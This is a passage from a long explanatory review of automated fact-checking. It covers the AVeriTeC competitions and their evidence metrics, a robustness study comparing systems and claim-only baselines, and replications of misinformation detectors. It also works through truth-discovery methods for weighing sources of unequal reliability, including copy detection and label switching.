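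The competition's top two systems swap places when ranked by plain accuracy. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports accuracy on AVeriTeC's development set, the 500 claims that teams use while building their systems. HUMANE's system, HerO, reached 75.2%, TUDA_MAI's system, InFact, reached 72.4%, and GPT-4o without any evidence reached 53.2%. But 61% of the claims in this set are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would beat GPT-4o and come within 12 points of InFact, the competition's winner.

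### A new metric in 2025

The second competition tested whether cheaper systems could check claims well. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) explains that nearly every competitive system in 2024 had depended on a proprietary model or a very large open one. The new rules allowed only models whose weights anyone can download, and systems had to average no more than a minute per claim.

The organisers also replaced the evidence metric. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, explain that the new score still counts a correct verdict only if the evidence passes a threshold, but a language model now judges the evidence. The method comes from Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*. The model splits the system's evidence and the annotators' evidence into separate facts, then checks which facts on one side have support on the other:

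- Recall is the share of the annotators' facts that the system's evidence supports.
- Precision is the share of the system's facts that the annotators' evidence supports.

The new method would catch the error about teachers' pay, because the system's evidence doesn't support the annotators' figure of £23,720, however similar the questions are. It is also less affected by harmless changes. When the researchers added repeated sentences to a piece of evidence, its METEOR score fell by 26%, while recall under the new method fell by 0.1%.

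In the second half of the full Ev2R score, a trained model estimates how strongly the system's evidence points to the reference label. This is meant to credit good evidence that the annotators didn't use. On the human-rated examples from 2024, the full score had a correlation of 0.50 with whether the evidence led to the right verdict, compared with −0.03 for the old metric.

The competition used only recall, however, and the correlation for recall alone depended heavily on the model doing the scoring. It was 0.31 with GPT-4o, 0.13 with Llama 3.1 and −0.19 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, so with Gemini, higher scores tended to go with worse evidence. Recall also doesn't solve the old problem of alternative evidence. In one of AVeriTeC's double annotations, one person used South Africa's rank in Africa to show how much alcohol its people drink, and the other used the average of 7.1 litres per person.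 Neither fact supports the other, so a system that found one would get no credit if it were scored against the other.

Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that CTU AIC won with a score of 33.17%. This is about half the winning score from 2024, but both the rules and the metric had changed, so the drop doesn't show that systems got worse.

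A later competition uses a related dataset, AVerImaTeC, whose claims combine text with an image. Systems must find evidence, give a verdict and write a justification. The organisers provide documents sufficient to check each claim, mixed with irrelevant and misleading ones. The competition's scores will not be comparable with those from 2024 or 2025 either.

### How splitting a text into claims changes its score

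A metric that counts facts needs a rule for separating one fact from the next. Ev2R treats each sentence as one fact, but sentences often contain several. In an example from Akhtar and colleagues, a single "fact" is that sliced onions may have some health benefits but there is no evidence that they cure colds. A system that found only the first half would get either full credit or none.

The choice can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the annotators' evidence on the NHS waiting list is "In July 2024 the list for planned treatment in England held 7.6 million cases. It held 6.4 million people." A system finds only the number of cases, in a source that makes the date and the type of list clear:

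| How the evidence is split | Facts found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One fact per sentence | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| The list is for planned treatment; it covers England; it held 7.6 million cases; it held 6.4 million people | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

With a cutoff of 0.6, the system fails under the first rule and passes under the second, on the same evidence. The finer split gives it credit for background details and reduces the weight of omitting the number of people, although that number refutes Streeting's claim.

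The same thing happens when researchers score a whole text by the share of its claims that are true, as a method called FActScore does. The sentence "The waiting list for planned treatment in England had 7.6 million people on it" is false, so it scores 0% as one claim. If researchers split it into three claims (the list is for planned treatment, it covers England, and 7.6 million people were on it), two are true and it scores 67%. A writer could raise the score further by adding obvious truths.

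Akhtar and colleagues tested a similar method as an alternative to Ev2R. It split each claim into facts and counted how many of them the evidence addressed, without using the annotators' evidence. They measured how well this score predicted whether two sets of evidence led to the same verdict. With GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.46 on FEVER, 0.24 on AVeriTeC and 0.01 on VitaminC, a dataset built from revisions of Wikipedia articles. The correlation was near zero on VitaminC because the dataset pairs a claim with nearly identical passages, one supporting it and the other refuting it. The method gives a passage credit for addressing a fact whether it supports or contradicts that fact, so both passages score equally well.

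### Four datasets compared

Even with a perfect metric, we would not know how a system performs on kinds of claims it wasn't tested on. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested the same systems on four datasets. AVeriTeC pairs real claims with evidence from the web, and SciFact pairs biomedical claims written by experts with research abstracts. ClimateCheck has social media posts about the climate, which systems must check against 394,269 abstracts. ClimateFEVER pairs real climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia.

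Two of the systems came from the 2025 competition: CTU AIC's winning system, which the study calls AIC CTU, and Sanctuary. Usmanova and colleagues call Sanctuary the runner-up, but Yoon and colleagues report that their own system, HerO 2, ranked second. The study also included several claim-only baselines. The simplest gives each word in the claim a weight based on how often it occurs, and learns from the training data which words go with which verdict. These are the macro-F1 scores:

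| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Word counts, claim only | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Longformer, claim only | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with search | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| AIC CTU | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Sanctuary | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

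Sanctuary has the highest macro-F1 on three datasets, but on ClimateCheck it scores below random guessing and far below the word counts. Usmanova and colleagues take the strong claim-only results as a sign that many of ClimateCheck's labels can be predicted from the wording of the claims. They also blame poor retrieval, since searches often return the wrong documents because the posts use slang and hashtags while the abstracts use scientific language.

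The comparison on ClimateCheck is somewhat unfair to Sanctuary, though. Unlike Sanctuary, AIC CTU and the Llama models, the word-count model and Longformer, a small language model, were trained on labelled examples from each dataset. The result therefore reflects both a flaw in the dataset and the usual advantage of training on similar examples.

The paper also contains two incompatible sets of figures for ClimateCheck. In its breakdown by label, Sanctuary has F1 scores of 0.71, 0.45 and 0.37, which average 0.51, but the other table lists 0.31. For Llama 70B with search, the breakdown averages 0.50 and the other table lists 0.32. On the other three datasets, the two tables agree to within about a point for both systems. The word-count model beats both systems on ClimateCheck in either table, so the main finding holds. But Sanctuary's fall from 0.70 might be only about half as large as the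 paper reports, and searching might have helped Llama 70B instead of hurting it.

### Better evidence and a stronger model

Usmanova and colleagues tested how much poor retrieval matters by giving two Llama models the gold evidence instead of retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck and that improving it would help more than using a better model to judge the evidence.

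That is convincing for AVeriTeC but less so for ClimateCheck, where the smaller and larger Llama models had accuracies of 28% and 35% with retrieved evidence. Gold evidence added 14 and 15 points, which would bring them to about 42% and 50%, still below the 53% and 54% they reached with no evidence. These totals are approximate because the two experiments used slightly different search methods. Even so, finding the right abstract does not seem to be enough if a model cannot relate it to an informal post.

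Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the researchers repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, on small samples. They also tried a simple agent that could ask for a second search when it was unsure. The table shows accuracy:

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Three passages from one search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
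| A second search if needed | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Usmanova and colleagues emphasise the 49-point gap between retrieved and gold evidence on AVeriTeC, but the gap between gold evidence and no evidence is just as informative. With gold evidence, the model answered only four more AVeriTeC claims and one more ClimateCheck claim correctly than it did with none, so it could already answer most of them without evidence. The model may have memorised published fact-checks of the AVeriTeC claims, so this test cannot show how it would do on a new claim.

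The drop to 38.1% may also partly reflect how the study defined an error. Its prompts for the Llama models told them to answer "not enough information" if the evidence was insufficient. If the prompt for Claude was similar, Claude was following instructions when it gave that answer after receiving three irrelevant passages. The answer would still usually count as an error, because the reference label was usually "refuted". In that case, the score would measure the quality of the search more than the model's judgement.

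The agent's results are a weak test of agents in general. The agent could search at most twice, used the same simple word matching each time, and requested a second search for only about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims. A current system that can rephrase its queries, open pages and follow links might do much better.

Usmanova and colleagues also checked how many of a sample of 40 errors were really the model's fault. Two Claude models classified the errors, and both judged 38% of them to be wrong labels or open to debate. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55), and two models from one company may share the same blind spots. The researchers therefore suggest treating gaps of less than about five accuracy points as possible noise. This is a sensible warning, but 40 errors across four datasets are too few to set an exact limit.

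The paper ends with five recommendations:

1. Always include simple baselines. If a system doesn't beat word counts by more than five points on the kind of data it was built for, the improvement may not be real.
2. Test on several subjects, including at least one dataset unlike the training data.
3. Test retrieval and verdicts separately, by also giving the system gold evidence.
4. Report F1 for each label, because an average can hide a label that the system never gets right.
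5. Estimate how many labels are wrong before claiming a small improvement.

The fourth recommendation is useful even for reading this paper, since the breakdown by label reveals the conflicting figures for ClimateCheck. The third needs to be paired with a test that gives the model no evidence. Without that test, Claude's result with gold evidence would look like skill in reading evidence, when much of it may come from memory.

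### Replications of older detectors

Older results are hard to check because the data and code are often gone. *SoK: Machine Learning for Misinformation Detection* (Xiao and Mayer, 2025) reviewed 248 widely cited papers from 2009 to 2024. About 70% of those that reported performance reported an accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Fewer than 10% of the methods had been tested on data from the time of the study, and fewer than 5% in real time. Xiao and Mayer looked for the data and code behind 50 papers and found complete material for 14. They wrote to 27 other papers' authors. Nine replied, and six of them could supply code or part of the data.

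Only 15% of the 248 papers deal with individual claims. The rest classify articles, user accounts, social networks or whole websites, usually by indirect signs such as style or patterns of sharing. About 60% of the papers on claims also use such signs. The review is therefore mostly about tasks related to fact-checking, and it leaves a fuller discussion of language models to later work. But many of these papers present their methods as ways to detect misinformation, so it is fair to ask whether the methods work for that purpose.

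Xiao and Mayer chose three well-known methods whose materials they could obtain. The first was a 2021 neural network by Nasir and colleagues that labels news articles as real or fake. Xiao and Mayer reproduced its accuracy of 99.5% on ISOT, the collection in which all the true articles come from Reuters. On FA-KES, a set of 804 articles about the war in Syria, its accuracy was 52.1%. Because 426 of those articles are true, a program that labelled every article true would have scored 53%.

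They then tested whether the network responded to facts or to style. They took 100 articles each from Reuters and the New York Times and made half of them false by changing names, numbers and verbs while keeping the style. On the original articles, all of them true, accuracy was 72.7% for Reuters and 67.3% for the Times. On the edited sets it was 50.7% and 49.2%, no better than chance, as one would expect from a system that uses only the article's text.

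The second method, TrollMagnifier, looks for Reddit accounts that behave like known Russian trolls. The published results held up, but only one of the six signals reliably did better than chance on its own. That signal was how often an account commented on posts that trolls had also commented on. The method needs a starting list of known trolls and cannot find new kinds of behaviour.

The third method rates the credibility and political bias of 1,066 news websites using the text of articles, web traffic, social media accounts and other information. Xiao and Mayer reproduced the results and then removed these sources one by one. In 11 of 12 tests, text alone did about as well as all the sources together. They could not try the method on new websites because the code for collecting the information was missing. Only one of the three methods was therefore tested on fresh data, and it failed that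 test.

The three replications show that a result can be perfectly reproducible and still be weak evidence about misinformation. Running the same code on the same data confirms that the authors reported their score honestly, but it also repeats any shortcut in the data.

### Telling systems, data and metrics apart

When two scores differ, the cause is clearest if only one thing has changed. The results of AIC CTU and Sanctuary on AVeriTeC come close to this ideal, because Usmanova and colleagues scored both systems in several ways:

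| Measure on AVeriTeC | AIC CTU | Sanctuary |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC score with the 2024 metric | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Macro-F1 of the verdicts | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The systems and claims are the same in every row, so the reversal comes from the metrics. Sanctuary gave more correct verdicts, but only about 31% of them came with evidence that passed the METEOR test, compared with 88% for AIC CTU. These figures don't show whether Sanctuary found worse evidence or just worded it differently. Teams had also built both systems for the 2025 competition, which no longer used METEOR.

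The same table helps explain why the winning score fell from 63% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. With the old metric, the 2025 winner scores 54%, which would have put it third in 2024. The claims were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the new metric accounts for most of the fall. The limits on models and time probably account for less.

The mix of labels in a dataset can change a score just as much. In 2024 the winning system scored 0.73 on refuted claims, 0.64 on supported ones, 0.19 on those with conflicting evidence and 0.12 on those without enough evidence. Its overall score was 63% because nearly two thirds of the claims were refuted. With the same performance on each label, it would have scored 42% if all four had been equally common. Fact-checkers mostly publish checks of false claims, so a dataset made from their articles favours systems that do well on refuted claims.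 A newsroom screening every statement in a speech would face a very different mix.

Some failures do come from the systems themselves. AIC CTU scored exactly zero on ClimateCheck with the AVeriTeC metric. Usmanova and colleagues think this is because it builds a search index of every document, which works for AVeriTeC's 32,818 web pages but not for 394,269 abstracts. METEOR may also have contributed, since ClimateCheck has no question-and-answer pairs to compare with. But AIC CTU also did poorly on a simpler measure: its first five results included only 10% of the right abstracts, compared with 73% on SciFact.

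Large gaps within one competition are also probably real. TUDA_MAI beat the baseline by 52 points in 2024, came first on both groups of claims and shared the highest human rating for coverage. No known fault in the data or the metric could plausibly explain all of these results. Known faults could plausibly explain the two-point gap between third and fifth place, which depended on a few leaked documents and a metric that did not match human ratings.

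## The theory of combining sources of unequal trustworthiness

The AVeriTeC competitions don't separately test whether a system can tell a reliable source from an unreliable one. A system that only compares texts will accept Streeting's false claim about the NHS waiting list if it finds a news report with the same mistake.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues quote a rule for journalists, "never parrot or trust sources". Fact-checkers ask where their evidence came from and explain this to their readers. To do the same, software needs an estimate of how likely each source is to be right and a way to combine the evidence from several sources.

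### Weighing reports with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a report should change one's confidence in a claim. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. A source that is right 80% of the time, on true and false claims alike, affirms a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, so its likelihood ratio is 4. The table starts from even odds, although the right starting odds depend on how common false claims are among those checked.

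| Sources that affirm the claim | Calculation | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, right 80% of the time | 0.8 / 0.2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three independent ones, each right 80% of the time | 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Three that all copied one report of that quality | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Ten independent ones, each right 55% of the time | (0.55 / 0.45)¹⁰ | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
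| One, right 90% of the time | 0.9 / 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

Ten weak sources therefore count for slightly less than one good one. If the ten affirmed a claim and the good one denied it, the claim would be slightly more likely to be false than true, even though a majority vote would accept it ten to one.

Sources are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the claim is true, an error by one does not make an error by another more likely. Copying breaks this condition, and so does a confusing table that two reporters misread in the same way.

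Even a small chance of copying weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the three sources in the table copied one report. The probability that all three affirm the claim is then 0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.541 if it is true, and 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.027 if it is false. The odds fall from 64:1 to about 20:1, or to about 6:1 if the chance of copying is 50%. Three independent sources seldom make the same mistake, so when all three are wrong, copying is a likely reason.

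False reports do spread in this way. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which four web pages list Barack Obama's nationality as American and two list it as Kenyan. If each page is right 60% of the time and those are the only two possible answers, the odds for "American" are 1.5⁴ / 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. But if there are ten possible wrong answers and errors fall evenly among them, a page gives any particular wrong one only 4% of the time. Each page is then 15 times as likely to give the right answer as a particular wrong one, and the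 odds for "American" over "Kenyan" rise to 225 to 1.

This formula assumes that errors are spread evenly, which is a strong assumption. People who get the NHS waiting list wrong nearly all give the latest number of cases, such as 7.6 million, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

These calculations need each source's accuracy, which is usually unknown. Measuring it requires knowing which of the source's past statements were true. Truth-discovery methods start by guessing either how accurate the sources are or which statements are true, use that guess to estimate the other, and repeat until the estimates stabilize.

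Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the idea for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their model assigns each doctor a table of error rates, which lists the probability of each answer for each true state of the patient. The algorithm, which they called slow but sure, alternates between estimating the true answers from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those answers.

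*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the model's answer differs from the majority vote. Three annotators decide which of two meanings a word has in a sentence. The first meaning is correct in 20% of sentences, so its starting odds are 1 to 4.

- Annotator 1 chooses the first meaning. This annotator does so 75% of the time when it is correct and 40% when it isn't, a ratio of 1.9.
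- Annotator 2 also chooses the first meaning, with rates of 65% and 30%, a ratio of 2.2.
- Annotator 3 chooses the second meaning. This annotator does so only 10% of the time when the first is correct but 80% when the second is, a ratio of 1 to 8.

Multiplying all four numbers gives the first meaning a probability of only 11%. Even with equal starting odds it would have been 34%, because the third annotator is much better than the others. Useless annotators don't affect the result. For example, someone who chooses the first meaning 90% of the time, whatever the sentence, has a ratio of 1.

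The model assumes that annotators make errors independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* calls this the model's key assumption and accepts that it simplifies reality. The assumption is fairly safe for annotators who work alone, but not for websites that can copy each other.

TruthFinder, by Yin, Han and Yu (2008), in *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web*, applied the approach to websites. In its simplest form it uses two formulas:

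trust in a site = average confidence in the facts it states

confidence in a fact = 1 − the product of (1 − trust) over all sites that state it

The second formula gives the probability that at least one of the sites stating a fact is right, and it ignores sites that state something else. Suppose four sites each have a trust of 0.9, and three state that someone works for one company while the fourth names another. The confidences are 0.999 and 0.9, although at most one of the answers can be right. TruthFinder therefore uses a weaker version. Each site that states a fact adds −ln(1 − trust) to the fact's score, and the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × score)). The full method also lets similar values support each other, which the calculation below leaves out.

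Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, made up a small example that shows what can go wrong. Five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only A is right about all of them, and D and E have copied from C, with one error by E:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
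| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |
| **Correct answers** | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Trust after one round** | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The last row comes from one round of TruthFinder, worked by hand:

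1. Every source starts with a trust of 0.9, so it adds −ln 0.1, or 2.30, to the score of each answer it gives.
2. An answer from one source has a score of 2.30 and a confidence of 0.666. Two sources give 0.799, three give 0.888 and five give 0.969.
3. A's new trust is the average for its five answers: (0.888 + 0.799 + 0.969 + 0.666 + 0.799) / 5, or 0.82. C's is (4 × 0.888 + 0.969) / 5, or 0.90.

After one round, the method rates the only fully correct source as less trustworthy than E, which got four of its five answers wrong. The next round gives the copied answers even more weight. According to Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, TruthFinder ends up accepting all of C's answers.

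### Detecting copies

The same 2009 paper describes a way to detect copying from the data alone. Two good sources often agree because both are right, so shared true answers are weak evidence of copying. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence, since independent sources would usually make different ones.

Suppose that independent answers are wrong with probability ε, that a copier copies a share c of its answers, and that each question has n possible wrong answers. Comparing two sources then multiplies the odds that one copied from the other as follows:

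| For each question on which the two sources | Multiply the odds of copying by | With ε = 0.2, c = 0.8, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| give the same true answer | 1 + cε / (1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| give the same false answer | cn / ε + 1 − c | 400 |
| give different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 |

If the chance of copying was 20% beforehand, ten shared true answers raise it to about 61%, while one shared false answer raises it to 99%. A shared false answer is such strong evidence only when there are many possible wrong answers. A true-or-false claim has only one (n = 1), so a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by only 4.2. The test is therefore much better at catching sites that copy names and dates than fact-checkers who copy verdicts. It can also mistake a common misunderstanding for copying, although the paper includes a version that allows for popular errors.

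Using the table requires knowing which answers are false, so the algorithm alternates between estimating copying and estimating truth. For the five computer scientists, it first estimates the probability of copying at 0.87 for A and B and 0.99 for C, D and E. It then discounts the copied votes, which changes its estimates of which answers are true. The answers A and B share are now all rated true, so their probability of copying falls to 0.18. This version gets four of the five employers right. A version that also weights sources by accuracy gets all five right, and after 11 rounds it estimates A's accuracy at 0.97 and E's at 0.21.

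Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava then tried the methods on real data, the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books:

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weigh bookstores by accuracy | 79% |
| Discount copies | 83% |
| TruthFinder | 83% |
| Weigh by accuracy and discount copies | 87% |
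| The same, with support from similar values | 89% |

A hundred books are too few to show which of the last two methods is more accurate, but the advantage over voting is clear. Voting and the 87% method disagreed on 143 of the 1,263 books. The researchers checked who wrote these books and found that the 87% method was right on 119 and voting on 15.

Discounting copies helped more than weighing sources by accuracy. In one set of simulations with many copiers, methods that weighed sources by accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain vote, because the copies made bad sources look accurate. A vote among only the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most also did poorly, getting 58% of the lists right.

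The data were unusually favourable because each book had 19 listings on average, but fewer than 1% of the roughly 385,000 pairs of bookstores shared at least ten books. News sites rarely answer the same questions in such comparable form, and a new claim may have only two or three sources.

Rankings of truth-discovery methods are also inconsistent. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compared twelve methods and found that such comparisons are biased when researchers know the true answers for only a few items. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues, who built a tool called VERA for analysing conflicting sources, concluded that no method suits every case. They also note that truth is especially hard to estimate in a crisis, when very few observers can report at first.

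### Scoring the web by its facts

*Knowledge-Based Trust* applied these ideas on a much larger scale. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, all at Google, used 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from more than two billion web pages. They defined a source's trustworthiness as the probability that a fact it states is correct, and could estimate it for 119 million pages.

The extraction software made far more mistakes than the pages did, so a simple count would have attributed errors to sites that had not made them. The model estimates separately whether a page states a fact and whether the fact is true. In the example of Obama's nationality, five extraction programs read eight pages and produced 12 readings of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya". Three of the programs mostly agree with each other, so the model attributes many of the "Kenya" readings to errors by the other two.

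The researchers tested two ways to start the process. One gave every source an initial accuracy of 0.8, and the other first compared each source with Freebase, a large database of facts. They then scored how well the final estimates ranked true facts above false ones, with 1 being perfect. Starting from Freebase raised the score from 0.439 to 0.693. This gain may be partly circular, because Freebase also supplied the answers used for scoring.

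The scores differed greatly from popularity. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were among the top 15% of websites by PageRank, Google's measure based on links, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. The researchers also read facts from 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the others had high scores because of trivial facts. For example, a site about Hindi films mostly stated that the films were in Hindi. Two sites had been scored on facts outside their main subject.

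The largest of these studies left out copy detection, the step that had helped most in the bookstore test, because nobody had managed to scale it to billions of web sources.

### The mirror-image problem

Truth discovery has a limit that more data cannot remove. Suppose three sources label hundreds of claims true or false, and consider two possible worlds:

- In the ordinary world, A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%.
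- In the mirror world, A is right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and every claim that is true in the ordinary world is false.

Suppose A and B call a claim true and C calls it false. If the claim is true in the ordinary world, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. In the mirror world the claim is false, so A and B are wrong, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and C is right, with probability 0.3, which again gives 0.216. The probabilities are equal in both worlds for every claim and every pattern of answers, so we can't tell from the answers alone which world we are in.

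Statisticians call this label switching. According to *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023), repeated runs of the same estimation method can settle on opposite solutions, and averaging them gives a meaningless result. Agreement between annotators doesn't show which solution is right, since two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. Passonneau and Carpenter write that with too many such annotators the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies", though they had seen no sign of them in their own data.

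Researchers usually settle the matter by assumption. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list three common choices: every worker is right at least half the time, the workers are right at least half the time on average, or one named worker is right at least half the time. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for combining rough labelling rules, gives a formula for how quickly errors fall as more rules are added. The formula contains the square of the difference between the average accuracy and one half, so averages of 40% and 60% give the same result. It guarantees truth only with the added assumption that the average is above one half. TruthFinder's starting value of 0.9 has a similar effect, because it starts the search from the assumption that most sources are right.

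The assumption is reasonable for many subjects, and it can be very weak when there are many possible answers. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava show that voting among equally accurate independent sources favours the truth as long as each source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. If there were 100 possible wrong answers and errors were evenly spread among them, sources could be wrong almost 99% of the time and still meet this condition.

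The danger is greatest with yes-or-no claims and popular mistakes. A system that read only politicians' speeches and news stories might find more sources giving the wrong number of people on the NHS waiting list than the right one. Reweighting the sources would not reveal the error if they also agreed on everything else. NHS England's table would reveal it, but only if the system had some reason to trust the table more than the speeches.

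In principle, a little outside information is enough. Suppose we want to know whether a source is right 80% of the time or 20%, and we check five of its claims ourselves. If four are correct, the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of 80%. We can then infer whether each source we can compare with it is more often right or wrong. This method works only if the five claims are typical of the rest and the source's reliability stays the same from one claim to the next.

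### Grounds for trusting a source

Epistemic trust is the philosophical term for relying on what others say to learn about the world. According to *Social web and Wikipedia* (2025), the web makes such trust riskier because no general rules guarantee the quality of its content. Readers and systems therefore look for signs that a source deserves trust. Truth discovery can use each of these signs as an outside reference point, but each is open to objection.

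A source's past accuracy is the most direct evidence of its trustworthiness, but someone must have checked its earlier claims without relying on the source itself. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If a source got 80 of 100 checked claims right, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. If three independent sources agreed on a claim, the odds that it was true would be 17 to 1 with accuracies at the bottom of this range and nearly 400 to 1 at the top.

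A dishonest source can also build up a good record and then exploit it. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava simulated groups of falsifiers who tried to make their algorithm accept a false answer against 25 other sources. A thousand falsifiers who copied everything from one leader failed. But four were enough when the leader was right about everything else and the others copied only 80% of its answers, which partly hid the copying. Planting five false answers this way took more than 700 falsifiers, so the tactic works best for a single important lie.

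A source with direct access to an event, such as a witness or a statistics office, can know things that others can only repeat. NHS England has the records for the waiting list, for example, while a newspaper has only its press release. But access shows only that a source could be right. NHS England itself announced a fall in the list in a month when the list had grown. The people with the best access, such as a company's managers or an army's spokesmen, also often have the most reason to hide what they know.

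**Incentives.** A source has reason to be careful if it would suffer from being wrong, and it deserves suspicion if it profits from a particular answer. But a motive doesn't make a statement false, and outsiders often have to guess at motives. It is more useful to ask what the source would have said if the facts had been different. Suppose a party newspaper praises 95% of its government's successful policies and 80% of the failures, and criticises the rest. It is only about 1.2 times as likely to praise a success as a failure, so its praise is very weak evidence of success. But it is four times as likely to criticise a failure as a success, so its criticism is much stronger evidence of failure. A single reliability score for the newspaper would hide this difference.

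When a publisher corrects its mistakes openly, readers can find them, and NHS England corrected its release within an hour. But the number of corrections is hard to interpret, because a site with none may be excellent or may never admit an error. A corrections policy also doesn't reveal mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, and a correction doesn't reach pages that have already copied the original.

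Treating one respected source as always right distorts the estimates of how accurate the others are. Walter and Irwig discuss this problem in medicine, where researchers may assume that a senior clinician never makes a wrong diagnosis. If a senior and a junior doctor are each right 90% of the time about a yes-or-no diagnosis, and err independently, they will agree in 82% of cases. If the senior doctor's diagnoses are taken as correct, the junior doctor will appear to be wrong 18% of the time instead of 10%. The Google study used Freebase in a similar way. When Freebase and a web page gave different values for a fact, the researchers counted the page's value as false, even though Freebase could have been wrong or incomplete.

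None of these objections makes a ground for trust worthless, because evidence is useful if it is more likely to come from a good source than from a bad one. The grounds also fail in different ways. A falsifier can build a track record by getting easy facts right but cannot easily fake access to NHS England's data. Superficial signs are easier to imitate, and Xiao and Mayer warn that misinformation detectors based on them are easy to evade.

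### Why a site's rating says little about one article

A source's reliability varies with the subject. A newspaper may have full-time football reporters but nobody who can read a medical trial. Suppose 98% of 450 checked sports results from the paper are right, but only 60% of 50 checked medical claims are. Its overall accuracy is 94%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 16, but the ratio for a medical claim should be only 1.5.

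The obvious remedy is to rate sources separately for each subject, or even each page. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues divide sources by website, then by type of fact, such as dates of birth, and then by page. But 74% of the web addresses in their data supplied fewer than five facts, which is too few to judge a page by. When a group is too small, one version of their method merges it with others of the same kind, and if necessary with the rest of the site. The estimate then uses more data but is less specific to the page.

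This merging improved the results when every source started with the same accuracy. When the starting accuracies came from Freebase instead, merging lowered the score for ranking facts from 0.693 to 0.631. Detailed ratings seem to be more useful when there is some outside information to base them on.

An overall rating also describes a site's typical claim, but people rarely ask for typical claims to be checked. Imagine a site that publishes 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true. Readers send a fact-checker 40 of the 50 false claims, because they sound odd, and 60 of the true ones. The site is right 95% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time on the claims the fact-checker receives.

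An article's content is often better evidence of its trustworthiness than the name of the site. An article on the NHS waiting list that links to NHS England's table and explains the difference between cases and people deserves more trust than the site's average article. One that gives no source beyond "figures show" deserves less, even on a national broadcaster's site.

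## Experiments on how language models weigh sources

Truth-discovery methods give each source an explicit weight, but when a language model reads ten search results and writes a verdict, nobody can see how much each page counted. Researchers therefore give models conflicting documents, change one feature, such as the publisher's name, and record how the answers change.

### What made a passage convincing in 2024

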